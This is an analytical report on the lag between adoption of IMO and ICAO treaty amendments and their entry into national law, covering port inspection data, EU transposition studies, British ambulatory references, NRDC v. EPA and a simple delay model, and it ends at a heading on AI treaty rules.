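Inspection results don't show that about 97% of ships comply with the rules. Inspectors choose many ships because they look risky, which makes the fleet seem worse than it is. But they detain ships only for serious faults and can miss other faults, which makes the fleet seem better.

Rates also differ a great deal between regions. In 2025 the rate was 0.85% in the United States (U.S. Coast Guard, *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted*, 2026), 4.18% under the Paris MoU (Paris MoU, 2026) and 9.07% around the Black Sea (IIMS, *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*). The Black Sea figure is a share of ships inspected, while the Paris figure is a share of inspections, so the two are not directly comparable. The regions also differ both in their ships and in how they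 choose and inspect them.

None of these totals separates ships whose flag state had legislated from ships whose flag state was late. A proper test would take one amendment and compare the two groups in the same ports, allowing for the age and type of ship. The totals also cover all the rules together, so they don't show how many ships broke the sulphur limit in 2020. In the 2021 debate, Lord Tunnicliffe, an opposition peer, asked the government whether it had estimated how many ships in British waters did not meet the new rules. Vere gave no estimate.

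The evidence is better for ballast water, which a separate IMO convention covers. From September to November 2025, members of the Tokyo MoU used a special questionnaire about it in 6,930 of their 9,244 inspections. They detained 184 of those ships, but IIMS reports that only 30 of the detentions resulted from the questionnaire, or about one for every 230 inspections that used it. Serious failures were therefore uncommon on the ships inspected, though this figure leaves out ships with only minor faults.

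The campaign ended on 30 November, and New Zealand's law made the code for ballast water equipment mandatory only the next day. Before then, a New Zealand ship visiting other ports in the region could have faced questions about its ballast water. The campaign figures do not show whether such a ship's equipment met the code.

British aviation has a rare count of what people did before a rule became compulsory. Britain had a voluntary system for reporting new obstacles in the airspace before it required reports. The Civil Aviation Authority received about 4,000 notifications in the year to July 2019, Courts told the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee. That is a lot of voluntary reporting, but a compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many obstacles went unreported.

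Frequent inspections could explain why owners comply early. In 2025 Tokyo MoU members carried out 35,546 inspections of 19,980 ships, an average of almost two each. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* treats a falling casualty rate, and its correlation with the detention rate, as proof that the system works. The correlation is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because newer ships and better equipment could reduce both accidents and detentions.

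### When the rule is law but ships still break it

Many of the faults that inspectors find are unrelated to late legislation. Fire safety accounted for 16.8% of the deficiencies that Paris MoU inspectors recorded in 2025, and fire doors alone for 3.1%, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance*. SOLAS has required fire doors for decades, and a door that no longer closes is usually a maintenance problem that a new regulation would not fix.

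Certificates do not guarantee a ship's condition either. In 2025 inspectors around the world detained ships certified by ClassNK, a Japanese classification society, 425 times. They found 1,752 faults serious enough to justify detention, about four each time, according to IIMS's *Fire safety and ageing ships signal PSC compliance pressure*. Some certificates are fake. In May 2026 the Paris MoU's committee discussed the growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates, and it is writing guidance for inspectors on these cases (Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026)).

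Accident investigations also suggest that following existing rules matters more than adding new ones. The Nautical Institute reports that an IMO working group analysed 39 accident reports in 2025 and found management problems in 22 and a poor safety culture in 20. These categories overlap, and they may not reveal accidents that a missing regulation could have prevented.

Governments often lack the means to enforce the laws they pass. IMO's audits found missing penalties, and ICAO's found that states were much better at writing rules than at correcting known problems. Britain has about 100 inspectors for foreign ships and inspects around 1,300 ships a year. A government with no inspectors could reduce its domestic lag to zero and still see little change on board ships.

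### When practice runs ahead of the law

Early compliance is most likely when an inspector can detect a breach in port. IMO's sulphur limit was originally hard to enforce on the high seas. In October 2018 IMO therefore banned ships from carrying non-compliant fuel in their tanks as well as from burning it, so that inspectors could test the tanks in port.

The 2026 rule on lost containers is harder to enforce this way. An inspector may notice a damaged stack of containers but has to check the ship's messages to find out whether the master reported the loss. The strictest engine standard for nitrogen oxides is also harder to enforce, because it applies to new ships only inside certain areas, including the North Sea. An inspector can confirm that a ship has the right equipment but needs records to tell whether the crew used it in those areas.

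The threat of losing access to ports matters only to owners who need those ports. The Paris MoU issued 19 bans in 2025, more than in other recent years, but a banned ship can still look for work in another region. Port enforcement also depends on owners and flag states believing that inspectors apply the rules fairly. In July 2026 IMO's Council heard a complaint that port inspectors had singled out Panamanian ships during a trade dispute. In one month, Panamanian ships accounted for more than half of all detentions in the Tokyo MoU region, although the Tokyo MoU rates Panama as low-risk (InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session* (2026)). Panama has one of the world's largest registers, which could explain part of that share. A government that leaves enforcement to foreign ports has little control over such disputes.

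Manufacturers can spread a new standard without any inspection. The British department noted that most ships' engines already met the two less strict nitrogen oxide standards by design. Aircraft makers had probably also fitted 25-hour voice recorders to many new airliners before American law required them. Once a manufacturer has changed its standard model, even a customer who operates only domestically may get the new equipment, though this is less likely if the old version is cheaper and still on sale.

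Finally, companies can comply early only if the old national law allows the new practice. A shipowner can usually exceed a minimum standard, for example by fitting a better fire pump. But American shippers needed their regulator's permission to follow new dangerous goods rules early, and a barge owner cannot drop a survey that national law still requires, even after IMO has abolished it.

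## What makes the domestic lag longer or shorter?

Most statistical research on late transposition concerns the European Union. An EU directive sets a goal that each member state has to write into national law by a deadline, much as a party to SOLAS has to do with an amendment. The EU keeps a public database of the national measures, so researchers can compare thousands of cases. Delay tends to grow with the number of ministries and regional governments that have to act. Some countries have responded by removing steps, and Britain now lets many IMO amendments take effect without a new regulation.

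### What predicts late transposition

*Lost in Translation or Full Steam Ahead* (Kaeding, 2008) compared the deadlines of 67 transport directives with the dates of 367 national measures in nine member states between 1995 and 2004. States missed the deadline for 47% of the measures, and about a third of all measures were more than six months late. The longest delay was almost five years, for a Greek measure on boatmasters' certificates. A fifth of the measures took effect more than six months before the deadline. *Determinants of Transposition Delay in the European Union* (Kaeding, 2006) found that five countries had transposed only 39% of EU transport law on time from 1957 to 2004.

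König and Luetgert (2009), in *Troubles with Transposition?*, covered about 1,590 directives on all subjects from 1986 to 2002 in fifteen countries. In 46% of the 14,372 cases where a country reported its measures, at least one measure was late. The true share is probably higher, because they counted a measure as on time if it came in the same calendar year as the deadline. Delay increased with the number of national measures a directive needed.

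They also found more delay in federal countries, but the evidence is thin. Their federalism index has a single value for each country, and their model has a separate term for twelve of the fifteen countries, so the estimate seems to rest on differences between the other three, Austria, Finland and Sweden.

*When Europe hits the subnational authorities* (Paasch and Stecker, 2020) tests the effect of federalism better by comparing laws within one country. It covers 1,950 German acts that transposed 846 directives between 1990 and 2018. The national parliament was late with 45% of its acts, and the parliaments of Germany's sixteen states were late with about 90% of theirs. One late state is enough to put the whole country in breach. In 2005 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany over a water quality directive because five states had missed the deadline, although the national law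 was on time.

Some effect sizes in the table are changes in the odds of delay, where the odds are the chance of being late divided by the chance of not being late. The figures from Kaeding are converted from the paper's statistical model coefficients.

| Factor | Change in the odds of delay | Delay measured | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more actor able to block the measure | up about 30% | over six months | Kaeding |
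| First directive in a package | about 4.6 times as high | over six months | Kaeding |
| Last directive in a package | down about 88% | over six months | Kaeding |
| Major transport accident during transposition | down about 75% | over six months | Kaeding |
| A German state makes the law, not the national parliament | about 3 times as high | any | Paasch and Stecker |
| Suitable national law already exists | down 79% | any | Paasch and Stecker |

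Tripling the odds does not triple the chance. In the German data, it raised the predicted probability of delay from 61% to 82%.

The package result fits New Zealand's omnibus rule changes, in which the oldest amendments waited for the rest. The newest amendment in a package gets through quickly because work on the package is already under way. The effect of accidents suggests that governments can move faster when the public is paying attention. Kaeding also estimated that an election early in the process raised the odds of a long delay more than fiftyfold, but that estimate is too large to take literally with only 367 cases.

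Parliaments seem to cause less delay than one might expect. König and Luetgert contradict themselves on this point in their text, but in their results a larger share of parliamentary acts is associated with slightly less delay. On average, only about a tenth of the measures a country used to implement a directive were parliamentary acts. The British shipping minister likewise said that most of the time went on policy work before drafting.

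The structure of government explains less about the longest delays. When Paasch and Stecker looked only at delays of more than eighteen months, it no longer mattered whether a state or the national parliament was responsible.

### How far the EU results apply to treaties

Britain offers a rough comparison between EU and IMO rules. According to Kaeding, it transposed EU transport directives less than two months late on average between 1995 and 2004. By the end of that period, the same transport department was starting to fall behind on the IMO amendments that later formed its backlog. The department worked with the same Parliament and legal system in both cases, but only the EU could take Britain to court. Such cases can lead to large fines. In 2005 France had to pay €20 million for ignoring EU fishing rules, and faced another €57.7 million for every six months the breach continued.

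The causes of delay in implementing directives probably apply to treaty amendments more than the length of the delay does. A treaty body that cannot impose fines should expect longer lags from the same governments. But a technical annex usually leaves states less to decide than a directive, which often lets them choose how to reach a goal, and this could shorten the lag.

Most EU states are late at first in putting directives into national law, even under the threat of court action, but nearly all catch up eventually. In December 2025 the European Commission counted 1,022 single-market directives that states should have transposed. The average state still had 1.1% of them to finish, but for the seven directives whose deadlines had passed in the previous three months, the share was 61.9%. Overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average. The Commission advises governments to start planning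 before the EU formally adopts a directive, as Britain would have to do to implement IMO amendments on time.

### Ambulatory references in Britain

If a British regulation tells shipowners to comply with a chapter of SOLAS, a court would ordinarily read that as the chapter as it stood when the minister made the regulation. With an ambulatory clause, the regulation refers instead to the latest version in force. Section 306A of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, added by the Deregulation Act 2015, lets ministers write such clauses into shipping regulations.

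The results were visible on 1 January 2026. In a statement to Parliament two weeks earlier, the minister Mather, in *Changes to international maritime law*, listed 22 IMO resolutions that would take effect through nine sets of existing British regulations. Twenty of them applied from that day, so their domestic lag was zero. They included:

- a ban on firefighting foams containing PFOS, a persistent pollutant;
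- new fire detection and containment requirements for passenger ships that carry vehicles;
- electronic inclinometers, which record how far a ship rolls, on new container ships and bulk carriers of at least 3,000 gross tonnage;
- training for new seafarers on preventing violence and harassment.

The fire safety changes took effect through the Fire Protection Regulations 2023, which had already brought in resolutions dating back to 2003. The department used those regulations to clear that part of its backlog and included a clause that made it much less likely to build up again.

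Ambulatory references also save work on trivial changes. One of the amendments updated the qualifications for people who inspect protective coatings because the professional body that certifies them had changed its name. Without the clause, a British minister might have had to make a new regulation to adopt that change.

Mather wrote that only some British shipping regulations contain these clauses. An amendment on a subject that no regulation covers still needs a new regulation, and ministers may lack the power to make it. When Britain left the EU, it lost a general power to implement EU rules, and the 1995 act did not fill every gap. According to Hansard's *Merchant Shipping (Marine Equipment) Regulations 2025* (2025), this was partly why the government removed its own ships from the rules on marine equipment.

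Hong Kong uses a similar technique, which its government calls the direct reference approach. Its regulations refer to provisions of IMO conventions in whatever version applies to Hong Kong at the time. This suits a place with one of the world's largest ship registers and a comparatively small government, because officials do not have to redraft hundreds of pages of engineering rules in local legislation.

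### Notices, EU regulations and emergency rules

Britain also puts technical details in merchant shipping notices, which officials can update quickly. A notice has no legal force of its own. Robert Courts, the shipping minister in 2021, gave the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee the example of a regulation that requires a ship to carry the number of lifeboats stated in a notice. If officials change the number from two to four, a shipowner who still carries two commits an offence under the regulation, although its text has not changed.

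A notice saves time only if somebody issues it. New Zealand's notice on ship construction, for example, took effect almost two years late. An ambulatory reference protects better against neglect, because the new text applies unless a government stops it.

The EU can avoid national transposition by making a regulation instead of a directive, because a regulation applies directly in every member state under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. For example, the postponement of the 25-hour voice recorder requirement took effect across the EU 22 days after the Commission adopted it, and no national parliament had to act.

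However, the EU first has to write an ICAO or IMO amendment into its own regulation, which can take a year or more. Some regulations also need national measures, for example to name an inspectorate or set penalties. The European Commission includes five such regulations in its statistics on directives. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway follow single market rules without being EU members. A new EU act applies to them only after a further delay, when it is added to their agreement with the EU.

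Emergency powers let a regulator act first and consult afterwards. In the United States, an agency can issue an interim final rule without prior public comment if it has good cause, such as an urgent danger. ICAO banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft from 1 April 2016, less than six weeks after its Council voted. PHMSA wrote the ban into American law, after Congress had ordered it to act, with an interim final rule on 6 March 2019 that took effect the same day. The emergency procedure saved months of consultation, but the domestic lag was still 35 months because the agency started late.

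### Why the United States cannot simply copy Britain

American agencies can also refer to an outside text without copying it, which US law calls incorporation by reference. But the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal regulations, approves only a particular edition, and its rules exclude later amendments. PHMSA therefore has to make a new rule for every edition of the dangerous goods codes.

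The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the proposal and comment period in PHMSA's rulemaking. It also requires agencies to respond to important comments and usually to wait at least 30 days before a final rule takes effect. An automatic update would skip these steps, so the people affected would have no chance to object to the change in their own country.

Congress could remove some of these obstacles by passing a statute that refers to later versions of a treaty. It has done so for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include amendments that have entered into force and "adjustments", which are quicker changes that the parties can adopt without ratification. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide, a pesticide. In 1998 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to follow the treaty's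 phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year.

### NRDC v. EPA

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit considered what else the parties to a treaty can decide for Americans. The Montreal Protocol banned developed countries from producing or consuming methyl bromide from 2005, except for "critical uses" agreed by the parties. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for sixteen uses. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also decided that governments should authorise new production only if available stocks were insufficient.

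The EPA's rule of December 2004 authorised the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting the stocks, which seem to have been at least as large as the American allowance. It also let farmers with non-critical uses draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, pointing out that the Clean Air Act allows exemptions only so far as they are consistent with the Protocol. NRDC argued that the parties' decisions limited what the EPA could do, because the Protocol leaves the exemptions to the parties. The EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the other conditions were not binding.

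The court ruled for the EPA, holding that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. It found nothing in the Protocol to suggest that the decisions would bind national courts. The Protocol contained only an agreement to agree later, and the decisions filled gaps in the treaty without interpreting any of its words. The judges compared the case to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and said nobody would think that this had changed American law.

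The court also had constitutional concerns. If the decisions were law, Congress might have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. The judges read the statute in a way that avoided the problem, so they did not rule on it. A note on the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), therefore treats the court's constitutional remarks as dicta, comments that do not bind later courts.

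The holding is narrower than it may sound. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not need to consider whether Congress can adopt adjustments in advance. Judge Edwards, who wrote separately, called the holding "precise and limited". The court also confirmed that the executive can carry out international decisions within the powers that statutes give it. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a blog post by an international lawyer, still described the case's implications as far-reaching and questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments.

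The ruling gives drafters of any treaty, including one on AI, a reason to put technical limits in an annex with a formal amendment procedure. A later decision by the parties might bind the United States politically but be unenforceable in American courts. Even a formal amendment would be enforceable there only if a statute clearly adopted later versions or an agency issued a new rule each time.

Issuing a new rule need not take long. The EPA proposed its methyl bromide rule five months after the parties' decision and published the final version in December 2004, before the ban began. For 2006, the parties' report is dated July 2005, and the EPA published its rule in February 2006, about five weeks into the year. Without a rule, American farmers would have lost access to new supplies of the pesticide, so the industry had a strong reason to want the EPA to act quickly. An amendment that only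 adds costs gives industry no such reason.

### Objections to automatic adoption

One objection to ambulatory references is that a national parliament loses its chance to examine the rules. Members of the British Parliament can question a minister about a new regulation and, in principle, reject it. Under an ambulatory reference they do not get a vote. The government has promised to tell them about the changes in a statement, but Mather made that statement on 16 December 2025, after the window for objecting to the latest SOLAS amendments on the list had closed on 1 July. Parliament could have asked for a domestic regulation to override an amendment, but that would have put Britain in breach of the treaty.

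A statement at the start of the objection window would be a stronger safeguard, because members could still press the government to object. Parliament also loses less than it may seem to, because it rarely rejects technical regulations. In the British backlog, peers complained mainly that the government had not produced the regulations.

Criminal law raises a more serious difficulty, because breaking a shipping regulation can be an offence and people should be able to find out what is a crime before they act. If a committee in London changes the offence by adopting a resolution, someone who reads only the national regulation will miss the change. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee had a related worry about notices, which can contain both advice and binding requirements. Its chair was concerned that guidance could become regulation without anybody noticing.

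Governments can reduce this risk by keeping the offence and the maximum penalty in national law, so that only the technical standard changes. They can also publish each change with its starting date. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency issued guidance on all the amendments in the December statement. The international interval also gives companies more than a year's notice of an IMO amendment. A treaty with a much shorter interval would protect them less.

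Companies also have to be able to get and read the text. IMO sells many of its consolidated codes, so a small operator may have to pay to find out what the law requires. IMO's official languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. A country that works in another language needs time to produce a reliable translation before it can fairly prosecute anyone. US law requires that any text an agency incorporates by reference be reasonably available to those it affects. A treaty body could go further and publish every binding text for free.

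Automatic adoption lets a foreign body make national law. The usual reply is that the state helped negotiate the amendment and could have objected, which is more convincing for a country with a large delegation and experts who read every proposal than for one that missed the meeting. A legislature can limit the power it gives away by restricting automatic updates to technical annexes and letting ministers suspend a particular update. Suspension has to be quick and public, or companies will not know which version applies.

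### What no legal device can fix

A new training requirement needs people to teach it as well as a regulation. When the new training on violence and harassment became mandatory, British officials had to give guidance to every approved training provider so that courses would include it from 1 January 2026. A country short of instructors would have struggled to do the same.

Automatic adoption can make equipment problems worse because it puts international deadlines straight into national law, even those that are too early for manufacturers, such as ICAO's for distress tracking. IMO allowed for this by giving manufacturers three years to adapt to its new rule on ventilation for enclosed lifeboats, which took effect in January 2026 but covers only lifeboats installed from 2029.

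Some amendments also leave decisions to national authorities. The new rule on coating inspectors accepts two named qualifications or an equivalent "as verified by the Administration", so an official has to decide what counts as equivalent. Changes to ships' energy efficiency plans require flag states to check and approve parts of each plan. Britain could adopt the wording of both amendments automatically, but someone still had to assess the qualifications and review the plans.

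Leaving choices like these to each country slows governments down. Kaeding found that directives giving states more discretion were more likely to be up to six months late. IMO could save governments time by settling more details in the amendments themselves, but negotiators sometimes leave a point to each country because they cannot agree on it.

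## How do the objection window and the domestic lag add up?

The two delays overlap if a government prepares its national law while other states can still object to an amendment, and run one after the other if it waits. A simple model shows how large the difference is and why shortening the objection window may not make an amendment bind companies any sooner.

### A formula for the total delay

Count time in months from adoption, and let:

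- i be the international interval, which includes the objection window and any further wait before the amendment enters into force or applies;
- s be the time from adoption until the government starts work on its national law;
- d be the time from that start until the national law takes effect.

The government is ready s + d months after adoption. If that is before the international date, assume it makes the law begin on that date. The time from adoption until companies are bound is then

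max(i, s + d),

meaning the larger of the two numbers. The domestic lag is

max(0, s + d − i).

If a government starts before the vote, s is negative. To finish on time, a government has to start no later than i − d.

The table uses 24 months for d, the British shipping minister's rough estimate for one instrument. It compares the SOLAS minimum interval of 18 months with an interval of eight months, as in some ICAO amendments. The objection window closes after about 12 months in the SOLAS case and four in the ICAO case.

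| When the government starts | 18-month interval: law takes effect | Domestic lag | 8-month interval: law takes effect | Domestic lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before adoption | month 18 | 0 | month 18 | 10 |
| At adoption | month 24 | 6 | month 24 | 16 |
| When the objection window closes | month 36 | 18 | month 28 | 20 |
| At the end of the international interval | month 42 | 24 | month 32 | 24 |

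If a government starts work on its national law when an amendment is adopted, companies are bound after 24 months whether the interval before the amendment binds the state is 18 months or eight. With the shorter interval, the state is bound ten months earlier, so it is in breach for 16 months instead of six.

A shorter interval does help with governments that wait for it to end, because they start ten months sooner. But persuading such a government to start at adoption would save 18 months under SOLAS without changing the treaty.

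Speeding up the national process also helps only up to a point. Under SOLAS, an amendment doesn't enter into force until at least 18 months after adoption, so a government that starts work at adoption gains nothing by finishing sooner. If the interval were eight months, the government would benefit from shortening its process to as little as eight months.

### Three British rules from one IMO session

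In June 2021 the IMO's environment committee adopted several MARPOL amendments at one session. Britain had to write at least three of them into law, which makes them a small test of whether a government that intends to implement amendments on time can do so.

One amendment exempted unmanned barges. IMO set 1 May 2022 as the date on which it would count as accepted unless enough parties objected, and it entered into force on 1 November. Britain planned to lay its regulations before Parliament on 10 October, 22 days before that, but the Queen's death delayed this to 5 December.

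In a letter to the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, the minister described this as just one month after the international date, but that counts only the time until the regulations were laid. The regulations, Statutory Instrument 2022 No. 1234, took effect on 27 December, so the domestic lag was eight weeks. The plan had no spare time, so the whole eight-week delay in laying them became lag.

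Barge owners had to wait longer for instructions. Britain published its guidance, *MGN 676 (M) Unmanned non-self-propelled barges*, on 13 February 2023 and left a similar exemption from air pollution surveys to later regulations. The delay mattered little because owners could keep their old certificates.

The other two measures were new limits on ships' carbon intensity and a ban on heavy fuel oil in Arctic waters. The amendments containing them entered into force in November 2022, but the requirements began later, and the periods in the table start from those later dates.

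| Measure adopted in June 2021 | International start | British law | Months from adoption to international start | Months from adoption to British law | Domestic lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barge exemption | 1 November 2022 | 27 December 2022 | 16½ | 18 | 8 weeks |
| Carbon intensity limits | 1 January 2023 | 24 April 2023 | 18½ | 22 | almost 4 months |
| Arctic heavy fuel oil ban | 1 July 2024 | 3 January 2025 | 36½ | 42½ | 6 months |

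The carbon intensity date comes from *The Merchant Shipping (Prevention of Air Pollution from Ships) (Amendment) Regulations 2023* (2023), and the Arctic ban date comes from *The Merchant Shipping (Prevention of Oil Pollution) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

Of the three cases, the department had the most notice of the Arctic ban but was latest in putting it into law. In December 2022 the minister had written that work was under way to have the law ready before July 2024. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the department spent much of that period clearing its older backlog. A general election in July 2024 may have added to the delay. Still, the Arctic ban is a reason not to treat s and d as fixed, because a distant deadline may lead officials to start later or work on something else first.

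For part of the carbon intensity package, d was effectively zero. According to the Department for Transport, new forms for two of the ships' certificates became British law automatically on 1 November 2022, through an ambulatory reference. The main requirements needed a new instrument.

The Hong Kong Marine Department's *2022年商船(防止油類污染)(修訂)規例* (2022) introduced the barge exemption certificate on time, on 1 November 2022. The same regulation delayed one section until 1 July 2024. That section was probably the Arctic ban, which began that day. Because Hong Kong set both dates in 2022, it did not need a second instrument two years later.

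### Why governments wait

A government that drafts rules before the vote on an amendment runs a real risk that the amendment will never bind anyone. IMO approved the text of its Net-Zero Framework, a fuel standard and emissions charge for ships, in April 2025. It postponed the vote that October and still had not adopted the framework in December 2026. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that negotiators are now preparing a new text. A ministry that began drafting in April 2025 would have to redo at least some of its work.

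Most technical amendments are less contentious. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* covers a batch of SOLAS amendments that the committee approved in draft in June 2025 and took up for adoption in May 2026. Nobody had commented on the drafts about broadcasting safety information and inspecting ships remotely, and the committee confirmed them subject to editorial changes. It modified a draft about a new digital radio system after South Korea submitted a paper. All of these changes are due to enter into force on 1 January 2028. A government that started when the committee approved the drafts would have 30 months, six more than a 24-month process needs.

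After the vote, the remaining doubt is whether enough states will object to block the amendment. Suppose objections blocked one in every hundred adopted SOLAS amendments, which is probably too high a rate for technical changes. A ministry that always waited for the objection window to close before drafting would avoid one wasted draft but start the other 99 at least a year late.

A government could also do the analysis and drafting during the objection window, then sign the regulations in the six months that SOLAS and MARPOL leave before entry into force. Britain's barge regulations came into force only 26 days after they were signed. Instruments that need a vote in Parliament take longer, but six months should often be enough if the draft is ready. Doubt about objections is therefore a weak reason for a lag of several years.

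Governments also wait because other work is more urgent. The United States told ICAO in 2022 that states, industry and ICAO all have limited resources and have to set priorities. A ministry that is late may face few consequences in the meantime. The Department for Transport expected enforcement by other countries to make British ships meet the carbon intensity limits anyway, as it had with the sulphur limit. Officials who believe this have a reason to work first on rules that only they can enforce.

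### When a rule needs every state

Some rules work one country at a time. A better fire pump protects a ship's crew whether or not other flag states require one. Other rules fail if a single state is missing, for example because companies can move a banned activity there. The protection then begins when the slowest state is ready, or on the international date if that is later:

max(i, largest value of s + d among the states).

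The barge exemption, for example, became law in Hong Kong 16½ months after adoption, in Britain after 18 and in New Zealand after 53½. Hong Kong did not have to wait for New Zealand, because each administration can exempt its own barges. But a safety rule that worked only once all three had made it law would not have started working until December 2025, more than three years after it entered into force.

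Even if each state is usually on time, a large group of states will often include at least one that is late. If each state has a 90% chance of being on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all of them are on time is 0.9ⁿ for n states. That is 35% for ten states and 12% for twenty. Delays are partly related, since a pandemic or a badly drafted amendment can hold everyone up at once. This makes the chance that all are on time somewhat higher than the formula gives, but it doesn't make the slowest state any faster.

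For such a rule, drafting help is most useful in the country that would finish last, which is often the one with the fewest lawyers, because speeding up the average state does not help.

### When amendments form a queue

So far we have assumed that no amendment has to wait for the ministry to finish another. Suppose instead that the ministry can handle only one at a time, each takes 24 months, and a new one is adopted every 18 months. The ministry can start on the first amendment at adoption, on the second six months after its adoption, and on the third 12 months after its adoption. With the SOLAS minimum interval, the lag is six months for the first amendment, 12 for the second and 60 for the tenth.

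This ministry works as fast as before, but amendments arrive faster than it can finish them, so the queue grows by six months with each one. A second team of the same size would bring the lag back to six months for every amendment. Combining several amendments in one instrument would also help if that took less time than handling them separately. If amendments to the same text keep arriving at this rate, the ministry will end up adopting versions that have already been replaced, as the United States did with dangerous goods.

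A treaty body can limit how often amendments arrive. ICAO's Assembly has a policy that no annex should change more than once in a calendar year, and that the common dates on which amendments become applicable should be at least six months apart where practicable. It also wants standards to be stable enough for national regulations to keep up. But the yearly limit applies separately to each of ICAO's 19 annexes. According to the same resolution text, which the United States attached to its 2022 paper, many states have trouble "keeping pace with frequent amendments".

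### Phase-in periods can hide the lag or add to it

Many amendments give existing ships or equipment extra time. Call this phase-in period p. If the amendment sets a fixed calendar date, companies have to comply after

max(i + p, s + d) months,

so a government can be late with its law without affecting them. If p starts only when the national law takes effect, they have to comply after

max(i, s + d) + p months,

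and the government's delay adds to the total. With i = 18, s + d = 24 and p = 12, the fixed date gives 30 months and the second method 36.

IMO set fixed dates for the Arctic fuel ban. Britain's guidance, *MGN 704 (M+F) Prevention of Oil Pollution* (2024), gives a start date of 1 July 2024 for some ships and 1 July 2029 for all. The later date applies to certain newer ships, such as those delivered since August 2010 that can carry at least 600 cubic metres of fuel, according to the *Explanatory Note* to the British regulations. British law was ready six months after the ban's start date for the first group, but four and a half years before the start date for the rest.

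American dangerous goods rules have used the second method. The 2024 rule gave companies a year from its publication to comply, so the regulator's delay pushed the compliance date back by the same amount.

### The four-year cycle for SOLAS

SOLAS amendments usually take longer than the 18-month minimum because IMO brings most of them into force together, every four years. The committee had agreed on this practice earlier but let it lapse, then reinstated it in 2014. The rules are in IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014). The first date was 1 January 2020, followed by 1 January 2024, 2028 and 2032.

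An amendment has to be adopted at least 18 months before one of these dates to take effect on it. The deadline for 2028 was therefore 1 July 2026. The amendments of May 2026 were adopted a few weeks before that deadline, so they take effect about 19 months after adoption. Anything adopted just after the deadline takes effect in 2032, almost 66 months after adoption. The SOLAS amendments of May 2016 took 43 months for the same reason.

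If votes were spread evenly over the four years, the average interval would be 42 months. A government with a 24-month process that started at adoption would be late only for amendments adopted in the last six months before a deadline, or one eighth of the time. But ships would be bound 42 months after adoption on average, compared with 24 if IMO always used the minimum. The cycle reduces the domestic lag mainly by delaying entry into force for everyone. A government that waited until entry into force to start its process would still be 24 months late, and its ships would be bound after 66 months on average.

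In return, shipowners and ministries know years ahead when the rules will change. A ministry can prepare one package for each date, but it gets most of the work at once, so the cycle suits ministries that plan ahead better than those that start close to the date.

IMO can bypass the cycle in exceptional circumstances. One is a serious accident or near miss, if similar incidents are likely to affect much of the world's fleet and the existing rules are inadequate. Another is an urgent change in another body's rules. The codes for dangerous goods and solid bulk cargoes have their own schedules. IMO also added the date of 1 January 2026 because of the pandemic, according to *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025), a guide by the British classification society Lloyd's Register. The rule on lost containers entered into force on that date.

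Governments can voluntarily apply amendments ahead of the cycle. In June 2025 the committee adopted new rules for the ladders and other equipment that harbour pilots use to board ships. The rules enter into force on 1 January 2028, but IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation V/23* (2025) encourages governments to apply them sooner. Some requirements will take effect later, at surveys from 2029 on, according to DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*. The rules on inspecting and maintaining the equipment apply from 2028 to all ships the regulation covers.

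### Time before the vote

The formula counts from adoption, but much of the delay may come before that. If b is the number of months from the first proposal to the vote, companies are bound b + max(i, s + d) months after the proposal. For ICAO's small amendment on meteorological services, b was more than three times i.

For the Net-Zero Framework, b is still growing. In 2023, IMO set its target of net-zero emissions by about 2050. According to Gao, under the outline being discussed in December 2026, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would begin in January 2030. The delay comes from governments' disagreement about whether ships should have to pay for their emissions, and none of it from an objection window or a national legislature.

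IMO is deliberately taking a slower route with its code for autonomous ships. The committee adopted a voluntary version in May 2026, which has applied since 1 July. It expects to gather experience before making a mandatory version, which should enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report*. Companies and ministries can use the voluntary version in the meantime, so some governments may have national rules well before the vote on the mandatory one.

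A long b can therefore shorten the domestic lag, but only if the text settles early. If the main requirement is in dispute for five years, a ministry has nothing it can safely draft during that time.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculations above treat d as a known number, but in practice it varies, and this alone causes lag. Suppose i is 18 months and a government that starts at adoption takes 12 months half the time and 24 months the other half. Its average time equals i, but its average lag is three months, because finishing six months early on one amendment doesn't make up for being six months late on another. A ministry that wants to be on time has to allow for delays, and Britain's barge plan made no such allowance.

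The international date can also move after governments have started work, as it did for ICAO's rule on tracking aircraft in distress. States that object to an amendment or lawfully defer it should be treated separately, because they are not late. A law may also need correcting after it takes effect. Britain's carbon intensity and Arctic fuel regulations both corrected errors in earlier shipping regulations, including one from 2008.

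## How fast could an AI treaty's safety rules change in practice?

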